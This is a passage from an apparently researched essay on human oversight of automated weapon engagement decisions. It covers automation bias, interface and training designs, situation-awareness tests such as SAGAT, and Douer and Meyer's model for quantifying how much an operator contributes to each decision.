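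The radiologists and the physicians both gave their own answer first, but the radiologists almost never changed theirs to match the machine's, while the physicians did so too often. The radiologists were experts doing their daily work. Nearly half the physicians had no professional experience and may have trusted the advertised 96 percent more than what they heard. Answering first seems to protect people from deferring too much only if they have good reason to trust their own answer. Approvers who have seldom classified a track without help may resemble the physicians.

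### Tests closer to weapons

No known published trial has had people who approve engagements judge a track before seeing a recommendation to fire. The closest experiments cover only parts of the problem. Love and colleagues describe one by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which participants decided whether a photograph contained a camouflaged soldier before seeing a machine's judgment. They preferred their own answers even though the machine was more accurate. Participants in the drone experiments preferred the machine's answers to their own, perhaps because they had only a fleeting memory to go on.

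Researchers in Canada have developed Cognitive Shadow, a tool that learns to predict the decisions an expert would make. *Comparing Two Decision Support Modes Using the Cognitive Shadow Online Policy-Capturing System* (Lafond, Labonté and colleagues, 2020) describes one mode in which the tool recommends a decision and another in which it reacts to the operator's decision. In the second mode, the operator judges first, and the tool interrupts only when the operator does something unexpected. Because the tool learns from experts' past decisions, it can catch an operator's slip, but it adds no evidence about the target and will repeat the experts' habitual mistakes.

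*Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulation for testing the tool, but the only results so far are from people working without it. Thirty-five participants, mostly students, classified contacts on a map by counting suspicious features. Two or fewer meant friendly, three or four meant uncertain, and five or more meant suspect. Their classifications were correct about 81 percent of the time, but in the three main scenarios they missed between 25 and 40 percent of the suspects.

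A computer can count features without error, so a trial of the tool on this task would mainly show whether the tool catches slips, not whether operators contribute information the computer lacks.

### Rehearsing the machine's failures

An army could expose operators to the machine's errors in training instead of changing the order of events at the console. People often miss an automated system's first failure but catch more of the later ones, so a crew that met its first failure in a simulator might be better prepared for one in combat. Training in which the machine is always right has the opposite effect. Dratsch and colleagues gave their radiologists ten correct suggestions first to establish the system's credibility.

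Exposure to an aid's errors is not enough to make people notice them. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment met 20 wrong verdicts in 40 recordings, but they seem to have received no feedback on their answers, and most noticed nothing wrong. Feedback may also reduce trust in the aid too much. Love and colleagues describe a forecasting experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who saw an algorithm make a mistake lost more trust than people who saw a human make the same mistake.

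How often the machine fails in training also matters. Take the invented operator with a d′ of 1.7 and a machine whose "hostile" calls are right 95 percent of the time. If training has taught the operator that the calls are right only 75 percent of the time, they catch about three of the five wrong calls in every 100 instead of one, but refuse six or seven right ones instead of fewer than one. That could be worthwhile if a mistaken engagement is much worse than a missed missile, though the training has changed only the operator's criterion, not their ability to tell right calls from wrong ones.

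Training can improve sensitivity if it teaches operators what failures look like. Patriot instructors could replay false missile tracks beside real ones and tell crews which were which. But crews can't rehearse a fault that nobody has anticipated, and the track before the F/A-18 shootdown reportedly didn't resemble any of the earlier false ones.

### Displaying evidence in place of a verdict

After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, the US Navy set up a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its prototype display had separate windows for a track's profile, a comparison with normal behavior, and hypotheses about its intent. Liebhaber and Feher later reviewed studies of how Navy crews assess air threats, identified which data serve as cues, and proposed guidelines for a threat assessment display.

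A graph of altitude over time might have helped the crew of the Vincennes. It would have shown the airliner climbing, and would have been harder to confuse with the airliner's decreasing distance from the ship than a number read aloud. It might still not have helped the two men who had the correct altitude on their consoles and did not use it, so an evidence display may work better if the operator also has to commit to an assessment.

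*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that most forcing designs are inadequate because they still explain only the machine's decision. It proposes decision support that presents the evidence for different hypotheses. For an unidentified track, the system would list what fits a missile and what fits a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, and leave the conclusion to the operator.

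Making people work harder has no value in itself. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people received suggested puzzle solutions and text corrections with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations, which left people to fill the gaps, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but less than full explanations did. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A good evidence display should therefore make errors easy to see. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, people who know a subject well can often decide from the raw data, which suggests that trained approvers would need less explanation than students.

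### Error rates and accountability

Telling operators how often the machine errs takes no time during an engagement, and the wording seems to matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute told participants either how accurate a medical AI was or how likely it was to be wrong. Stressing the risk of error reduced the AI's biasing effect more. An army could try this by telling crews that a system is wrong one time in 20 instead of right 95 percent of the time. As with soldiers' identification aids, though, operators can't tell from the figure which call is wrong.

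Armed forces could also hold approvers accountable for their decisions to encourage them to think. Skitka's participants made more errors when they felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the instruments. This doesn't prove that making people responsible would reduce their errors, because paying less attention may have made participants feel less responsible. The robot in the drone experiments told participants that the decisions were theirs, but most still followed its random advice.

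What people are accountable for also affects how they use recommendations. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which workers followed AI recommendations less often when an evaluator could see how much they relied on them. It compares these workers' accuracy with that of unobserved workers after randomly reversing 14 percent of the unobserved workers' acceptances, which matches the drop in reliance. The same comparison would be useful for approvers, because an approver who refuses more recommendations when a superior is watching has shown judgment only if those refusals are better than random ones.

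Approvers who expect punishment only for shooting down friendly aircraft have a reason to refuse more often, and those who expect punishment only for letting missiles through have a reason to refuse less often. Either threat may change how readily approvers refuse without making them better at telling friendly aircraft from missiles. Holding them accountable for how they reached the decision, including whether they checked the altitude, seems more likely to produce judgment, but only if they have evidence to check and time to check it.

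### Minutes and seconds

Asking for judgment first suits planned attacks best. At the radiologists' average pace of 190 seconds per image, reviewing 1,000 targets would take about 53 hours, or between four and five 12-hour shifts. Real targets may need much longer, but a first look without the label would take little staff time compared with the rest of a campaign. Requiring officers to judge each person before seeing Lavender's rating would at least have made them look at the person's file.

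The method is poorly suited to engagements in which the approver has only seconds. In the earlier hypothetical engagement, the software fires after 12 seconds and an alert operator needs 10 to veto. If recording an assessment and then reading the software's assessment added three seconds, the veto would come one second too late.

In short engagements, the crew has to make the judgment earlier. A crew could classify tracks while they are still far away, and the software could require explicit consent before firing at anything the crew had marked as friendly. This might have helped the Gettysburg, whose crew could have identified the returning jets well before the engagement if it had had better information about them. It would not help against a false track that appears seconds before its predicted impact. Failure training and clearer displays also suit short engagements, because operators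 do most of the extra work beforehand.

Engagements like the Tornado's, which may have lasted about a minute, fall between these extremes. That is probably long enough for a crew to record an assessment first. But the crew that engaged the Tornado would have judged it by the same flight path and missing IFF reply as the software, and would probably have recorded "missile" too.

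## Measuring what the approver understood and contributed

If the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had recorded "missile" before they saw the software's label, the record would have shown their conclusion, but not what they knew about the aircraft when they reached it or how much crews like theirs influence what the weapon does. Researchers measure an operator's knowledge with tests of situation awareness, and two engineers have proposed a formula for the operator's influence.

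### Four ways to measure awareness

The best-studied test is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers stop a simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, hide the displays and ask about the situation. They then compare the answers with those of experts who have full knowledge of the scenario. An air defense approver who has been watching track 14 might be asked these questions.

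| Level of awareness | Question |
|---|---|
| Perceiving | Is track 14 climbing, level or descending? |
| Understanding | Do its speed and height fit a missile, a friendly aircraft returning to base, or both? |
| Projecting | If it holds its course, will it reach your position, the friendly air base or neither in the next minute? |

The first question would have exposed the mistake on the Vincennes, where crew members believed that a climbing airliner was descending. An operator who answers the first question correctly but not the second knows the numbers but not what they mean. Endsley and Kiris found this weakness in people who had worked under full automation.

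The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running and the displays on. The researcher asks one question at a time, sometimes through someone playing a role in the scenario, and records both the answer and how long it took. The operator may delay answering until a convenient moment.

In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate their own awareness on a scale after the task. This requires few resources and doesn't interrupt the task. Eye tracking doesn't interrupt it either. It records where operators look and for how long, so it mainly measures perception.

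Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, compared such methods using 14 systematic reviews covering more than 477 studies. They recommend SAGAT as the best current practice, provided that researchers follow its rules. The first freeze should come at least three minutes into the scenario, and later ones at random times, three to six minutes apart. Each should last no more than two minutes and include about 10 to 15 questions. Researchers should not merge the scores for different levels of situation awareness.

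These rules suit the slow build-up of air traffic better than an engagement. An engagement that lasts a minute could include only one freeze, so researchers would need many scenarios to learn what approvers understand during it.

### How well the tests work

A good test of awareness should detect real differences in awareness. Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, counted how often each test detected a difference that researchers expected, such as one between experts and novices or between two kinds of automation. SAGAT detected the expected difference in 85.5 percent of 152 studies, and in 94 percent of the 64 studies that used it as intended. SPAM detected it in 64 percent of studies.

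These figures are good evidence that SAGAT responds to something real, but they probably overstate its sensitivity. Inclusion in the group of 64 required an adequate sample size, and larger samples detect more differences whatever the test. The method also assumes that the researchers' expectations were right. If a new display did not improve awareness as expected, a test that correctly found no difference would count as a failure.

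Endsley invented SAGAT, and Moens and colleagues point out that all the evidence they found supporting its validity came from her own reviews. Those reviews cover more than 200 studies by many different researchers, but Endsley decided how to count them.

Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, criticize one of those decisions. To judge how closely awareness correlates with performance, Endsley scored and selected published results by statistical significance, which exaggerates the correlation. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3 and every study has 20 participants. With so few people, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be significant, so only about one study in four would find a significant result, and each of those would overstate the correlation.

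A newer review, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), pooled 265 effect sizes from 87 studies and found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. If "moderate" means a correlation of 0.3, an operator in the top half for awareness would be in the top half for performance about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

For engagement approvers the association could be weaker still, since someone who consents to everything performs well as long as the machine is right.

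### When people rate their own awareness

Research on self-ratings suggests that asking approvers whether they understood the situation yields poor evidence, though it is the most natural question for an inquiry to ask. Moens and colleagues report that some studies found moderate correlations between SART, a self-rating, and tests such as SAGAT, but most found no significant correlation.

Self-ratings of awareness seem to capture how confident and how busy people felt. In one study, researchers asked operators questions about the situation and how sure they were of each answer. Operators who rated their awareness higher on SART were more confident in their answers, but their answers tended to be less accurate.

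People may also overrate their awareness when a task went well and underrate it when the task went badly. Two approvers who understood their engagements equally well could therefore rate their understanding quite differently if one engagement was a successful intercept and the other a fratricide.

Confidence is still worth measuring alongside knowledge. People who judge their own awareness accurately tend to monitor automation better and respond more effectively when it fails. An approver may call headquarters when unsure whether a track is friendly, but has no reason to call when wrongly confident.

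Observers' ratings of a crew's awareness, which are based on its behavior, have similar limits. In a study of 14 people from the infantry, these ratings agreed with SAGAT scores. But in health care, where researchers have used such ratings most, observers often agree with one another less about awareness than about other skills, probably because they can't see it directly.

Eye tracking does not rely on opinions. *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, reviewed how well eye tracking and other bodily measurements match direct tests of situation awareness. According to Moens and colleagues' summary, only four of the ten studies that compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant of it found a significant correlation. How often and how long people looked at something was more informative than blinking or pupil size, which also change with workload.

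Eye tracking would be most useful for establishing whether an approver looked at the evidence. It could have helped Skitka find out whether her students ever looked at the correct gauges. But it could not show how someone interpreted a number, so even proof that the two men on the Vincennes had looked at the correct altitude would not have shown what they believed.

### Interruptions, memory and crews

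Critics argue that freezing a task disturbs the awareness that SAGAT measures. None of 11 studies found that freezes harmed performance or raised workload. Six of 15 studies of SPAM did find such harm, even though SPAM interrupts less obviously. It is still unclear whether the questions change what people know. An approver who has just been asked whether a track could be a friendly aircraft may consider that possibility for every later track, which would make them look more alert than they are on an ordinary watch.

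Another objection is that SAGAT tests memory. Experienced operators may not bother to remember a track's speed if they can call it up with one key press, and they would score lower on SAGAT for that. Endsley's review found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, which suggests that the test doesn't simply reward a good memory. But this finding doesn't rule out that operators lose points for facts they know where to find but haven't memorized.

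An approver of a planned strike can look things up, so a test with hidden displays may understate what they could have known. An approver with only seconds may not have time to look. SPAM could measure how long looking takes, because it times people as they find an answer on a working display. Its weakness is that operators can defer a question until they are less busy, but an approver responding to a missile can't wait.

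Awareness may also belong to a crew. Researchers distinguish *team awareness*, everything the members know between them, from *shared awareness*, what they all know. Suppose each of three crew members knows 60 percent of the relevant facts, independently of the others. Together they know about 94 percent, but only about 22 percent is known to all three. The person who consents to the launch knows 60 percent plus whatever the others pass on in time. On the Gettysburg, someone seems to have known that the aircraft was friendly, so the missing step was probably telling the person who consented to the launch in time.

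A related view is that awareness is spread across people, displays and tools, so testing individuals misses most of it. Moens and colleagues agree that performance in complex work depends on this wider system, but found few tools for measuring awareness across it. Methods that pause a task and ask operators what they expect cannot be used on a radar. They also repeat a warning that the idea of individual awareness can be used to assign blame, when investigators conclude after an accident that an operator "lost" it. The Gettysburg's investigators concluded that the captain had low situation awareness, which is accurate but does not explain why nobody gave him the information.

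Researchers can at least use SAGAT with whole staffs. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a training exercise that paused at two set times each day until staff members had answered a questionnaire on their screens. Armed forces could question approvers the same way during training.

### The share of a decision that comes from the person

An approver can understand the situation perfectly and still have no effect on what the weapon does. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a measure of that effect, with an autonomous weapon as their main example. It is the share of the uncertainty about the final action that remains for someone who already knows the machine's output:

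share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Y is the machine's classification, Z is the final action (engage or hold fire), and H is *entropy*, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For an outcome that happens with probability p, the entropy in bits is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty.

Suppose an aid recommends "engage" for half the tracks and "hold" for the other half, and the operator follows either recommendation 95 percent of the time. Without seeing the aid's output, an observer would consider both actions equally likely, so H(Z) = 1 bit. An observer who sees the output can predict the action correctly 95 percent of the time, and the remaining uncertainty is h(0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits. The operator's share is therefore about 29 percent. If the operator follows the aid 99 percent of the time, the share falls to about 8 percent.

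Douer and Meyer calculated the operator's share for an ideal operator, who knows how well the machine performs and combines its output perfectly with independent evidence. The share fell below 20 percent when the machine's sensitivity was more than double the operator's. They conclude that demands for a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", because a person can make the final decision on every engagement and still contribute almost nothing.

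The share rises again if the operator and the machine's designers weigh errors very differently. When the machine was three times as sensitive as the operator and both weighed errors alike, the share was under 10 percent. When their thresholds differed more than tenfold, it reached 40 to 50 percent, because a machine tuned to someone else's priorities is a less useful guide. This would apply to an approver who thinks killing civilians is much worse than the designers assumed.

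### Influence without judgment

The measure shows whether the operator departs from the machine's recommendations, but not whether the operator is right to do so. Suppose an aid assesses 1,000 tracks and recommends engaging 500 of them. It is wrong about 50 tracks: 25 that it recommends engaging and 25 that it does not.

| Operator | Correct decisions (of 1,000) | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|
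| Always follows the aid | 950 | 0% |
| Reverses it on exactly the 50 tracks where it is wrong | 1,000 | 29% |
| Rolls a 20-sided die and reverses it on a 1 | about 905 | 29% |
| Reverses it on 50 tracks where it is right | 900 | 29% |
| Always does the opposite | 50 | 0% |

An operator who catches every error can have the same overall refusal rate as one who refuses at random. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know which recommendations were wrong and compare how often each operator refused those with how often they refused correct ones.

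A low share doesn't prove a lack of judgment either. If the aid were wrong about only one track in 1,000 and the operator caught every error, the share would be about 1 percent, even though each refusal might save an airliner. The measure averages over all cases, so it gives no extra weight to the rare ones the approver is there to handle.

The result also depends on which cases researchers count. Suppose a system recommends engaging 100 of 1,000 tracks, and the approver refuses five of those recommendations and engages none of the other 900 tracks. Over all 1,000 tracks, the approver's share is about 6 percent. If a researcher counts only the 100 recommendations, the share is 100 percent, because the machine's output never varies and knowing it removes no uncertainty about the approver's decision. An armed force could report either figure for the same conduct.

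Douer and Meyer acknowledge that the model leaves out time. Approval by consent and approval by veto can therefore get the same score, although they differ most when the approver runs out of time. The calculation for weapons also assumes that the person and the machine use unrelated evidence. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had largely the same evidence as their software, so the model would overstate what such a crew could add.

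### Measured and felt contributions

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the predictions on 90 students in two experiments. The students acted as quality inspectors, using the height of a rectangle to decide whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed an aid's classification. They earned or lost points and learned after each decision whether they had been right. Douer and Meyer set the sensitivity of both the students and the aid, then asked the students how much they had relied on the aid and how much it had contributed.

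| Student's d′ | Aid's d′ | Ideal share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 1 (second experiment) | 2.3 | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 1 (second experiment) | 2.3, but flags most items | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The predictions were close except when a weak student had a strong aid. Those students should have left almost everything to the aid, but their share of the decisions was nearly four times the ideal. The student and the aid together reached a d′ of 2.0, while the aid alone reached 2.3, so the students would have done better by copying the aid. A rule that required approvers to have a large share of decisions could make those decisions worse.

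In the last row, the aid called 80 percent of items defective, and about half of those were. Its sensitivity was as high as before, but it was set to miss almost no defects. The students relied on it much less, as the model predicted. This is some evidence that approvers would discount a weapon system with a similar setting.

Students' sense of how much they had contributed correlated closely with their actual contribution (0.94 across the six conditions). Further analysis suggested that this sense depended mostly on how good they thought the aid was. Approvers rarely learn whether a recommendation was right, so they may judge the machine's quality, and therefore their own contribution, less accurately. The questions were also about reliance, and students sorting rectangles had no reason to feel guilt.

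Students also answered a question about whether a person using the aid "remains responsible". Their average answers ranged from 4.0 to 5.9, higher than the scores they gave their own contributions. Douer and Meyer put the two sets of answers on a common scale and concluded that people judge others much as they judge themselves. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, instead describe the laboratory work as showing that people assign more responsibility to others. Because the two questions were worded differently, the students' answers can't show which conclusion is right.

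### A tank of milk

Douer and colleagues also applied the measure to a real workplace, an Israeli dairy. A sensor tells the control room when one of 30 milk tanks is empty, and the operator presses a button to flush the tank with detergent. About once a month a faulty sensor reports that a full tank is empty, and an operator who flushes it ruins the milk.

With nearly five true alerts per tank each day, only about one alert in 4,000 is false. Operators estimated that, 90 percent of the time, they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty. So when an operator believes a tank is full despite an alert, the chance that it is full is only about 0.2 percent. Flushing a full tank costs 5,040 shekels on average and an unnecessary check costs 750, so the cheapest policy is to obey every alert, which gives the operator a share of zero.

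The researchers then described a case to five people at the dairy. An operator had obeyed a false alert on a busy morning and lost about 2,000 liters of milk. The shift manager, who had filled the tank half an hour earlier, was out of the room. A control room operator thought his colleague had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker thought he had acted wrongly and put most or all of the responsibility on him. Five people in one factory are too few to show how common this is, but an approver who caused a fratricide by following a reliable weapon system might well meet the same split between colleagues and managers.

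The supervisor argued that the operator could have called the shift manager. By the researchers' figures, calling before every flush would have saved little more than one shekel per alert on average, with about 144 alerts a day. The operator's policy was sensible, even though it led to the loss.

The same reasoning can give the opposite result for weapons because the stakes differ. A dairy operator who suspects a false alert should check the tank if ruining the milk is more than about 444 times as bad as an unnecessary check. For milk, the ratio is about seven. When an airliner is at risk and a planned strike can wait ten minutes, the ratio could easily exceed 444, and an approver with the same information should stop and check. When a missile is seconds away, checking could also lead to deaths. A share of zero is therefore sensible only for particular stakes.

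### What the scores could prove in an inquiry

Suppose investigators of a mistaken shootdown put 30 operators with similar training through a replica of the engagement and freeze it just before the decision. If only three realize that the track could be a friendly aircraft, the true proportion among such operators is probably between 2 and 27 percent. That would be strong evidence that the display or the training left most operators unaware of this possibility, so it would be hard to fault one of them for missing it.

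If most of the 30 do realize it, the investigators can reject a claim that nobody could have known, but they can't conclude that the operator who fired knew. Suppose 80 percent of operators understand such a situation, 5 percent of those fire anyway, and 90 percent of those who don't understand it fire. Of 1,000 operators, 40 would fire despite understanding the situation and 180 would fire without understanding it. The chance that an operator who fired had understood is then 40 in 220, or about 18 percent, even though 80 percent of operators understood the situation in the test.

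Good scores are also weaker evidence than bad ones because test conditions are easier than combat. Operators in a simulator know they are being tested, and may be rested and expecting a trick. Those who fail in these conditions would probably fail in combat, but those who pass might still fail when they are tired and have seen only correct recommendations for weeks.

Testing operators after they fire does not help much, because by then they have learned what the aircraft was. A score from earlier training would be free of hindsight but imprecise. If one freeze includes four questions about meaning, an operator who would know each answer 80 percent of the time gets two or fewer right about 18 percent of the time. There is also little evidence that SAGAT scores are consistent. In one study of nursing students, a common index of consistency, on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. Low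 values may partly reflect that the questions cover unrelated facts, but a test with such values is a poor basis for a finding against one person.

Douer and Meyer's measure can't be applied to a single launch because it describes an average over many decisions. Even 100 decisions can leave the estimate imprecise. An approver who departs from the aid in five of 100 balanced cases has a measured share of 29 percent, but the true figure could be from about 12 to 51 percent.

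Douer and Meyer contrast their measure with one that philosophers and psychologists use for single events. It gives a person responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's choice made the difference. An approver whose consent alone launches a missile scores 1, because refusing would have prevented the launch. If two officers both consent and either one's consent would have been enough, each scores 1/2. An operator who obeys every recommendation thus scores 1 on this measure but 0 on Douer and Meyer's. Neither measure accounts for what the operator knew.

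Investigators would learn more about that moment from records of the engagement than from any score, although those records were incomplete for the Vincennes and reportedly missing for the Patriot battalion in 2003. A log of the displays, combined with eye tracking, could show that an approver never looked at the altitude, which would support a finding of negligence if they had time to look. Evidence that they did look would not prove that they understood.

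Test scores may be better evidence about commanders than about approvers. A commander can see patterns that no single approver can, such as trained operators usually missing the machine's errors, or a unit approving thousands of recommendations without refusing any. If a commander who has seen such patterns still presents approval as a check on the weapon, the scores are evidence of what that commander knew.
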